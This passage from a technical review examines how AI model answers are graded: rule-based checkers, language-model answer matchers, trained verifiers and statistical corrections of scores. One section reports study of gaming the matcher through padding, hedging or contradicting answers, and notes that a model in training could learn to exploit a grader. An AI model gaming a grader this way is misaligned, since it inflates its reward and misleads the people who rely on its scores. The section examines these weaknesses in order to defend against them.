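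Settings also affect whether Math-Verify accepts answers that a grader may or may not be meant to accept. The string comparison accepted none of the boxed answers, while Math-Verify accepted 8.0% or 75.1% of them, depending on the setting. For numbers in scientific notation, Math-Verify accepted 0% under one setting and 100% under the other.

### Partial credit and the rope

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 physics problems whose answers are formulas. Its grader gives partial credit to formulas that are nearly right, using a measure called expression edit distance.

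The grader takes the last boxed expression, cleans up the LaTeX, converts it to SymPy and simplifies both it and the reference. If the two are equal, the response scores 100. If they aren't, the program treats each formula as a tree, in which every number, symbol, function and operation is a node. It then counts the fewest nodes that it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reference into the response. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference gives r, the relative distance:

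- r = 0: score 100
- r between 0 and 0.6: score 60 − 100r
- r above 0.6: score 0

Suppose the reference is 2L sin(ωt) and the response is 2L sin(2ωt). If each product counts as one node however many factors it has, the reference has seven nodes: two products, the sine, 2, L, ω and t. The response has one extra 2, so r = 1/7 and the score is about 46. Inserting or deleting a whole branch counts as fewer edits than changing its nodes one at a time. A branch of 10 nodes counts as 8 edits, so a response that omits one physical effect but gets the others right keeps more of its credit. *CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to equations, intervals and matrices.

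Partial credit spreads the scores out, which makes it easier to tell models apart. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems scored this way distinguish models about as well as 1,500 scored right or wrong. However, the score measures how closely the form of an answer matches the key. Someone who writes √(h/g) for the falling stone has used the wrong law of motion, but would probably earn some credit because the correct formula, √(2h/g), differs only by a 2.

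A more serious problem is that right answers can score nothing. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight P sit on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The question asks for the tension in the rope. The reference is (√6/18)P, and GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

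P/(3√6) = √6·P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P

so both are about 0.136P. Ansari and colleagues, who found the case, report that the grader gave it 0.

The most likely explanation is that the program failed to read the answer and recorded the failure as a completely wrong formula. The PHYBench grader gives 0 whenever an error occurs in formatting, conversion or computation, on the grounds that the model must have used the wrong format. Otherwise, two equal expressions should get 100, and the algebra isn't hard for SymPy, which normally puts both expressions into the same form as soon as it has read them. Ansari and colleagues don't identify the step that failed.

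Cases like the rope problem were common. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 100 PHYBench problems with public answers, and on 56 of them it never received full marks. Physicists then reviewed one response to each of those 56 and found that 40 were right and 3 were wrong, while the other 13 problems had faulty questions or keys. If the accepted answers to the remaining 44 problems were right, the grader accepted a right answer on 44 of 84 problems, or 52%. For most of the 40 it missed, it had five attempts to grade.

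On PRISM-Physics, another benchmark with a rule-based grader, 48 of 74 rejections were grader errors. One rejected response, to a four-part problem about a diver, differed from the answer key only in notation, such as x(t) instead of x. Scores on both benchmarks rose sharply after the physicists corrected the grading and removed the faulty questions.

### How often rules reject right answers

PHYBench is a hard case because its answers are long formulas. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common graders on more ordinary questions. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used in training, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference. The labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

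They report precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the same as sensitivity). On the mathematics datasets, precision was at least 0.99 for every grader. The table gives recall on responses from one strong open model of early 2025.

| Grader | Recall, range over four mathematics datasets | Average | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.78–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
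| Qwen-Math | 0.86–0.95 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.88–0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

VERL's grader mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, which raises their recall in mathematics by about six or seven points. All three do poorly on the general science questions, which cover subjects such as physics and finance and have much more varied answers. Even the best grader missed 42% of the correct answers to these questions.

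High precision doesn't guarantee that a grader catches wrong answers. If 900 of 1,000 responses are right and the grader accepts 837 of those along with 8 of the 100 wrong ones, its precision is still 0.99. But other studies are consistent with Huang and colleagues' figures. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

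They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were right. That percentage is a share of rejections, so it isn't directly comparable to the 10.4%, which has a different denominator. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the grader rejects 10% of the right answers and all the wrong ones. It rejects 80 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. As models improve, that share rises even if the grader stays the same.

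A rule-based grader's accuracy may also vary with the model being graded. Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models. Their explanation is that only strong models solve the questions with complicated answers, which the rules mishandle. A rule-based grader can therefore understate the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

Rule-based graders tend to err by rejecting right answers, because they accept a response only when some rule shows that it matches the reference. If a right answer uses a notation that the programmer didn't foresee, the grader rejects it. One of the graders rejected 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had the standard symbol for choosing 4 things from n.

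False acceptances have more specific causes, such as a tolerance that is too wide or a clean-up step that removes part of the answer's meaning. For example, Math-Verify's unit handling turns "10 cm" into 10. If the same step turns "2 ms" into 2, the grader will accept that wrong answer to the falling-stone question.

More rules would reduce the false rejections, but some comparisons can't be settled from the two answers alone. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different answers in an exact calculation but may be the same answer in an applied problem. On four collections of answers built for testing graders, exact matching was right 57.4% of the time on average and Math-Verify 65.8%, compared with 91.0% for a language model that also saw the question. Zhao and colleagues' system lets each rule return "correct", "incorrect" or no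 decision, and passes the undecided cases to a language model. It therefore keeps the speed of rules without automatically rejecting answers that the rules can't decide.

### What to report about the grader

Since the same responses can get very different scores from different graders, a published score needs to identify the grader that produced it. Xin recommends reporting its name, version, extraction settings and runtime, as well as the share of inputs on which it returned a verdict. The runtime matters because Math-Verify relies on a separate parsing library, ANTLR, and behaves differently with different versions of it. Tolerances and time limits belong on the list too. With invented counts, a sufficient statement could be as short as this:

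```
grader:      Math-Verify 0.9.0, ANTLR runtime 4.13.2
extraction:  boxed answer first; LaTeX and plain expressions
tolerance:   whole numbers exact; decimals to 6 places
time limit:  5 s per comparison
verdicts:    712 accepted, 271 rejected, 17 none
```

Xin tested version 0.9.0 of math-verify, which was released on 10 January 2026 according to PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify*. Results from 2025 must come from an earlier version, which may treat some answers differently.

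The best settings also depend on the purpose. For training, Hugging Face recommends switching off the repair of malformed LaTeX, so that the model earns a reward only for writing valid formulas. Strictness about formatting matters less when testing mathematical ability, and the training settings could give the same responses a lower score.

A quick check can catch many of these problems before any model takes the test. The tester submits each reference answer as if it were a response, in the format that models will use, and sees which ones the grader rejects. Every rejection reveals a fault in the grader or its settings. Xin cites a standard testing program that accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, so a model that copied every reference answer exactly would have lost about six points.

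## Comparing answers with a language model

A language model can compare two answers without a rule for every notation, and it can use the question to determine which differences matter. Chandak and colleagues call this method answer matching. The grader gets the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides only whether the response is equivalent to the reference.

A language model can also grade without the answer key and decide for itself whether the response is correct. The common term "LLM-as-a-judge" covers both methods, so readers need to check which one a paper describes. If a model answers 2000 ms to the question about the falling stone, a grader with the reference answer of 2 s only needs to convert the unit, while a grader without it has to calculate the time of the fall. On a hard question, grading without a reference can take as much ability as answering. *SoK*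 (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites research in which judges without a reference agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

For a few questions, matching is the harder task. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) containing a cycle. Finding a cycle is easy, but deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can take a lot of computation.

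### What the grader receives and returns

The instruction used for Humanity's Last Exam is a good specimen. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, reused it for a mathematics test, leaving out only the request for a confidence score. An instruction of this type, reworded for the stone, could look like this:

```
Question:   How long does a stone take to fall 20 m from rest?
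            Ignore air resistance and take g = 10 m/s².
Reference:  2 s
Response:   (the model's full reply)

Find the final answer in the response.
Decide only whether it is equivalent to the reference.
Treat the reference as correct. Do not solve the problem.
```

The grader returns three fields, the last of which is the verdict:

```
extracted answer:  2000 ms
reasoning:         2000 ms equals 2 s, so the answers match.
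correct:           yes
```

The grader therefore both extracts and compares answers, so nobody has to write search patterns. The middle field helps people who later investigate a surprising verdict.

Some graders choose from more than two labels. *SanSi* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label answers to 3,000 questions as correct, partial, hedged or wrong, where "hedged" meant that the response offered several candidates, one of them right. Only "correct" counted towards the score. When Claude graded 500 of the answers again with a reworded instruction, its decision on whether the answer was correct stayed the same for 98.0% of them. This shows that the grader was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

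Another option is to use several graders. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) took the majority verdict of three models that had the reference answer. Their verdict matched the human annotators' majority label on 95.33% of a sample of 200 responses, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 91.90%. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a majority label is less affected by individual mistakes than one annotator's label.

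### How much the reference answer helps

In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues tested several grading methods against human verdicts. For both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, they had people grade 800 free-form responses from four leading models against the reference answers. The annotators used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute per response on average. The analysis used only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators judged suitable for answering without multiple-choice options.

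Larger models given the reference answer, such as DeepSeek-V3, agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without the reference answer did clearly worse. For the strongest of these, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

The human graders also relied on the reference, so this experiment measures whether models and people agree about equivalence. It can't show whether the reference was right. If a judge without the key accepted a correct response that the key contradicted, that would count as the judge's error.

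Chandak and colleagues also graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH problems, using Math-Verify's verdicts as the ground truth. The table shows agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
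| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option assessed separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The two DeepSeek-V3 rows make the most informative comparison because only the task differs. A model about 400 times smaller, given the reference, also did better than DeepSeek-V3 did without it. The multiple-choice figures are low because the model was answering a different version of the question. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were cases where the model passed but its free-form answer was wrong.

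Assessing each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, even though its agreement with Math-Verify was only 0.43. The scores were close because it marked roughly the right number of answers correct, though often on the wrong questions. The top rows also call for slight caution, because Math-Verify sometimes rejects right answers and the matchers' verdicts may have been correct where they differed from it.

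Stronger models still need the answer key to grade answers. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, as a grader in November 2026. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the answer key from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. The graders had either the key and its tolerance rule, the passages and database queries that the system had used, or only the question and answer.

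| Grader | What it was given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key and tolerance rule | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key and tolerance rule | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |

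Opus's chance-corrected agreement with the truth fell from 0.982 with the answer key to 0.557 without it. The retrieved material barely helped, because many questions required something like a median over hundreds of papers, which can't be worked out from eight passages. Such questions make the test unusually hard for a judge without a key. But Opus also accepted 35% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper, where a plausible figure may belong to a different device from the one in the question.

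With the retrieved material, Opus's grades put overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out. The errors of the weaker judge, Qwen3-14B, didn't cancel out. Without the key, it gave the top rank among the six systems to the one that looked nothing up, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right. Even with the key, Qwen3-14B was not a good grader, so the choice of model still matters when a reference is available.

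References also help graders on more ordinary questions. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 2,000 responses, half of them correct, and had at least two people label each one. Removing the reference lowered most graders' accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. When graders had the reference, their mistakes often involved answers that gave several values in a different order or contained an unsimplified expression.

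### What it costs

Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it requires a second model. They added up the cost of running 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Most of the cost came from generating the responses, which were longer when the models saw options. A model would typically solve the problem first, find that its answer wasn't among the options, and then try again or work through them one by one. The total cost of answer matching was about the same as multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and lower with Llama-4-Scout, a cheaper model.

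Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *xVerify* that grading alone cost $13.09 when GPT-4o graded a test set of 6,122 responses, or about a fifth of a cent per response. At that rate, grading 100,000 responses of similar length would cost roughly $210, while experts would need more than 8,000 hours to read them. Having GPT-4o reason before each verdict raised the cost for the test set to $20.15. Accuracy rose by about half a point on that set and fell slightly on a second one.

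### Verifiers trained for the task

Chen and colleagues' own system, xVerify, is a family of language models trained only to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. To make the training data, they collected responses from 15 models on 17 benchmarks and had GPT-4o label each one twice. People checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed. The researchers then added variants of the same answers, such as equivalent formulas, renumbered options and different closing sentences, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

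The models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all exceeded 95% accuracy on the developers' two test sets, where people had checked every label. The smallest model reached 96.85% on the first set, about the same as GPT-4o. A verifier of that size can run on modest hardware, which is useful in training, where it may have to grade millions of responses.

Outside tests of xVerify give lower figures. Yan and colleagues measured 91.95% for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 94.0% for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. On a harder set of 1,000 responses that had split five general models three to two, xVerify scored 83.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 70.9%. Selecting responses this way puts general models at a disadvantage. A grader that rejected every response would also score 70.9% on this set, because 709 of the responses are wrong.

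*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with another benchmark, contains about 4,000 expert-labeled answers to university-level science and mathematics questions. A 9-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 89.07% of them correctly when it saw only the boxed answer. Trained verifiers tended to reject correct answers written in unfamiliar forms, while general models were more likely to accept wrong ones. Anyone using a trained verifier on a benchmark with many chemical names or biological terms may therefore need to check its accuracy there first.

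### Turning repeated mistakes into code

AutoVerifier, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, leaves the language model unchanged and builds rules around it. The system learns these rules from 5,000 labelled examples:

1. It grades the examples and collects its mistakes.
2. It groups similar mistakes, and a language model drafts a "rule card" for each group, stating when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to make no decision.
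3. If fixed steps can carry out the comparison, the card becomes code. Otherwise it becomes advice in the grader's instruction.
4. The system runs the new code on all 5,000 examples and discards it if it introduces any error.

In one card about missing units, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference answer is 6.79 Nm and the response is 6.79. The rule accepts the bare number only because the question specifies the unit, and it gives no verdict if the response contains several final numbers.

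On four public collections of graded answers, AutoVerifier averaged 93.05%. GPT-5.4-mini, the language model it uses, scored 91.03% on its own with the standard instruction and 91.29% with the improved one, so most of the gain came from the code. The code settled 32% of the cases without calling the model, and none of those verdicts contradicted the human labels. People can also read and edit the code's rules, unlike what xVerify has learned.

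Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the verifier's remaining disagreements with the labels and attributed 27 to verifier errors. The other 53 involved a doubtful label or a question that left unclear which answers count as equivalent. If those 80 are typical, the verifier is clearly wrong on only about 2% of all answers, and a better verifier couldn't raise the measured accuracy much further.

Borderline numbers often cause this ambiguity. Suppose a model answers 2.02 s for the stone because it used g = 9.8 instead of 10. If a matcher is told only to look for equivalence, either verdict is defensible, and two matchers may well disagree. Greater mathematical ability doesn't help, because the matcher hasn't been told how much error the test's author would allow. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the tolerance in the grader's instruction: 1% for a looked-up value, 5% for a median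 and an exact match for a count. They didn't test Opus with the key alone, so their results don't show how much of its accuracy depended on the tolerance rule.

### When the grader disbelieves the key

A matcher is supposed to accept whatever agrees with the reference, but it also has its own answers to many questions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict by replacing the references for questions from four datasets with wrong answers. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be either another goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or a random person who had never played football.

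For each question, the researchers also prepared two one-sentence responses, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions accepts the response that fits the reference it was given and rejects the other. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the worst of the four datasets when they swapped the reference.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
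|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

GPT-4o's worst result was on science questions, where its score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It would have scored 50% by rejecting every response. The graders' most serious failure was rejecting responses that plainly matched the swapped reference.

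The researchers attribute this to the graders' own knowledge, and they have good evidence. When they replaced the reference with the grader's own answer, the loss almost disappeared, even though that answer contradicted the original key. Losses were also larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about.

A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's largest loss to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss on the same questions to 66.2 points, though step-by-step reasoning helped when the replacement was plausible. Larger Qwen models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. GPT-5's small losses suggest that the problem is smaller in stronger models, but many testers use small or older graders because they are cheap.

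When a grader overrules a wrong key, the error goes unreported. If a key is out of date and the grader accepts the current answer, the error stays in the test, and the score depends on that particular grader's knowledge. If the grader had rejected the answer, an auditor reviewing the rejections could at least have found the error.

### How the judge changes the ranking

Ballon and colleagues measured the effect of replacing one judge with another. They revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, as Omni-MATH-2. They set aside problems that were missing a figure, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise unusable, which left 4,181. Two judges then graded five models' answers against the same key. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to grade the original test, and the other was GPT-5 mini.

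| Model tested | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with one judge and third, just behind GPT-5, with the other. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi 3.9 points higher. Because the grading error differs between models, it changes their ranking.

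To find out which judge was wrong, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Among the cases where the question and key were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%. Usually it had failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5's answer was (3 + √93)/6.

The 96.4% covers only the 8% of GPT-5's answers on which the two judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was therefore wrong on roughly 7% of all the answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. Judging from the scores, it rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so GPT-5's total score changed by only one point.

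GPT-5 mini did worse where the key was wrong, because it followed the key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, (9, 2) works because 85 is divisible by 17. GPT-5 gave the full family of solutions, and GPT-5 mini rejected it for including pairs that weren't in the key. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because the four listed pairs were among the solutions.

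Neither judge handled unanswerable questions well. Ballon and colleagues had set aside some problems, including 28 for which GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed a missing figure. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge 27. A grader instructed to choose between only two verdicts cannot report that the question itself is broken.

### Padding, hedging and empty responses

Developers who know that a language model will grade their model's responses may try to influence the grade through wording. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested three easy ways of doing this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, using questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They had models pad their responses, offer several vague answers when unsure, or put the right answer first and contradict it later. They then used four matchers to compare the responses with the reference answers.

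In general, none of this raised the scores, and it often lowered them. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a very small matcher, which gave inflated scores on GPQA-Diamond and in some conditions accepted every response.

Yes-or-no verdicts were also harder to inflate than scores between 0 and 1. With vague multiple answers on GPQA-Diamond, at most 9.4% of responses went from rejected to accepted for any combination of matcher and model. On the continuous scale, 13% to 49% of the scores rose. Part of that difference arises because any increase on the continuous scale counted as a success, even one from 0.3 to 0.4.

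Khatore and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that superficial features can sway language-model judges, and some judges accept responses with no content. Both findings can hold because they concern different inputs and different measures. A padded or hedged response still contains something to compare with the reference, and the extra text gives the grader more chances to find a conflict. A response with no content leaves nothing to compare, and the grader's instructions may not cover that case. An average over thousands of ordinary responses is also of little use for detecting a rare input that a particular grader always accepts.

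Rare inputs that fool the matcher matter most in training, where a model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Khatore and colleagues used fixed instructions that didn't adapt to the matcher, so their results don't cover a model that learns to exploit it. A grading program can guard against the simplest case by rejecting any response from which it can't extract a final answer before asking for a comparison. For published tests, Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that an unusually high score from the matcher alone would arouse suspicion.

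## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

A grader's error rates on one test are a poor guide to its error rates on another, because they depend on the form of the answers and the models that write them. Testers can measure the errors directly by having experts regrade some of the responses, then estimate the score a perfect grader would have given.

### Drawing a validation sample

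Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the grader accepts 700 of the responses and rejects 300. Experts then regrade 100 responses from each pile. They need both piles, because false acceptances occur only in the first and false rejections only in the second. With invented results, the sample might look like this:

| Sample | Right, according to experts | Wrong, according to experts | Responses that each one represents |
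|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted | 99 | 1 | 7 |
| 100 rejected | 26 | 74 | 3 |

The sample contains a third of the rejected responses but only a seventh of the accepted ones, so these counts need weights. Weighting each response by the number it represents gives 693 right and 7 wrong answers among the accepted responses, and 78 right and 222 wrong among the rejected ones. Sensitivity is then 693/771, or 90%, and specificity is 222/229, or 97%. Without the weights, sensitivity would be 99/125, or 79%, which is too low.

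The specificity estimate depends heavily on the single wrong answer in the accepted sample. It would be 100% if the experts had found no wrong answers and 94% if they had found two. A tester who needs a more precise estimate has to regrade more of the accepted answers.

The experts should grade the two piles mixed together, without seeing the grader's verdicts, because a doubtful answer may look worse to someone who knows the grader rejected it. They also need written rules for borderline cases. Chandak and colleagues had annotators rate each match from 1 to 5, allowed a 1% error in numerical answers, and rejected answers less specific than the reference. Each annotator needed about five minutes to grade four responses to a GPQA-Diamond question, so a sample of 200 responses would take one person about four hours.

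Each model needs its own sample, because a grader's error rates can differ from one model to another.

### Deriving the correction

The grader accepts two kinds of response: right answers that it recognises and wrong answers that it fails to catch. The observed accuracy is therefore

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy gives

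observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true accuracy gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed accuracy is 70%, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.98, the true accuracy is (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.68/0.88, or about 77.3%. At that accuracy, about 773 of 1,000 answers would be right. The grader would accept about 695 of them and about 5 of the 227 wrong ones, which gives the observed 700 out of 1,000.

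Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for scores given by language models. They also show that an imperfect grader overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the rates above, the change from overrating to underrating comes at a true accuracy of about 17%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, it comes at 75%.

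The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the grader's error rates are the same for two models, the measured difference between their scores is J times the true difference. With J = 0.88, models that are truly 10 points apart will appear 8.8 points apart.

### How much uncertainty remains

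The corrected score is uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions and because the experts regraded a limited number of responses. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where p is the observed accuracy, θ the corrected one, n the number of test responses, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of right and wrong answers in the validation sample:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

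Suppose the experts can grade 200 responses. The table compares ways of using those grades when the observed accuracy is 70%, the true accuracy is 77.3% and the error rates are those given above. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and treat the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger set.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score, no correction | 70.0% | ±2.8 points |
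| Formula, error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers | 77.3% | ±6.1 |
| Formula, error rates from 168 right and 32 wrong answers | 77.3% | ±5.3 |
| Expert grades for 200 random responses, grader ignored | 77.3% | ±5.8 |
| Expert grades for 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses, weighted | 77.3% | ±3.5 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin, but its range of 67.2–72.8% doesn't include the true value. The 168–32 split follows a rule from Lee and colleagues that puts more of the experts' time where errors add most to the uncertainty, which here is in measuring sensitivity.

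The last method does best because it doesn't need the formula. In the invented sample above, adding the weighted counts gives 693 + 78 = 771 right answers out of 1,000. The formula is more useful when the error rates come from another source, such as an earlier test, and nobody has regraded the current responses.

Using the grader isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues compared the formula with having people grade a random sample of the same size. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the formula to give the more precise estimate, even in the most favourable case, where true accuracy is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. Graders that match answers to a key will often meet it, because that task is much easier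 than deciding which response people will prefer.

### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the error rates from the validation sample also apply to the responses it corrects. Suppose two models each have a true score of 77.3%, but the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for the first and 0.84 for the second, which uses less familiar notation. Their observed scores are 70.0% and 65.4%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 77.3% and 72.0%, which widens the false gap from 4.6 points to 5.3. The smaller J is, the more the correction widens such a gap.

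*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case among the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows estimates of this difference from two judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
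| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with error rates shared across both models makes the mistake larger and the intervals too narrow. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). With separate error rates for each model, the intervals are no longer too narrow, but dividing by such a small J makes them too wide to be useful.

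PPI++, the method that Fiedler prefers, starts from the experts' grades for a random sample of the model's own responses and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = experts' accuracy on the sample + λ × (grader's score on the whole test − grader's score on the sample)

Suppose the experts find 79% of a sample right, while the grader accepts 72% of the sample and 70% of the whole test. With λ = 0.74, about the best weight for the running example, the estimate is 79 − 0.74 × 2 = 77.5%. If the grader is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the experts alone. This makes the method more stable than the formula, but in the biology comparison it still overstated the size of the difference by about nine points, though it got the direction right.

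Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because, unlike PPI++, it stays accurate when the share of right answers differs between the validation sample and the test, as long as the error rates are the same. Fiedler is more concerned that the error rates will differ. That concern seems more pressing when comparing models, because graders often treat models differently. If experts can regrade a sample of answers from every model, the tester doesn't have to assume equal error rates.

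Checking for unequal rates isn't a complete safeguard either. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The formula with shared rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval for that gap included zero.

Fiedler's judges were unusually weak for a test with an answer key. Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the key and a tolerance rule, and the error rates they measured give a J of 0.976. At that level, the correction makes little difference to the score. Improving the grader is often more worthwhile than correcting a bad grader's scores. The correction also can't remove errors caused by a faulty answer key if the experts grade against the same key.

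Fiedler recommends that published results state the correction method, the size of the validation sample and whether models shared that sample. They should also include sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J when models are compared. If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better-looking result.

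### Why raw agreement misleads

Many papers report a grader's agreement with human graders, the share of responses on which both give the same verdict. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the grader accepts all 100, agreement is 90%, even though the grader caught none of the wrong answers. Guessing also raises agreement. Chandak and colleagues point out that a grader able to judge only 60% of responses can reach 80% agreement by guessing on the rest.

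Scott's pi corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

To find Pₑ, average the two shares of "right" verdicts, which are 0.90 for the human and 1.00 for the grader. The average is 0.95 for "right" and so 0.05 for "wrong". Two graders who each gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The result is

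π = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.005/0.095 ≈ −0.05

which is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, multiplies each grader's own proportions instead of averaging them. That gives a chance agreement of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90 and a kappa of exactly 0. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, prefer pi because kappa treats a difference in leniency between the graders as part of the chance baseline, when that difference is one of the things a tester wants to detect.

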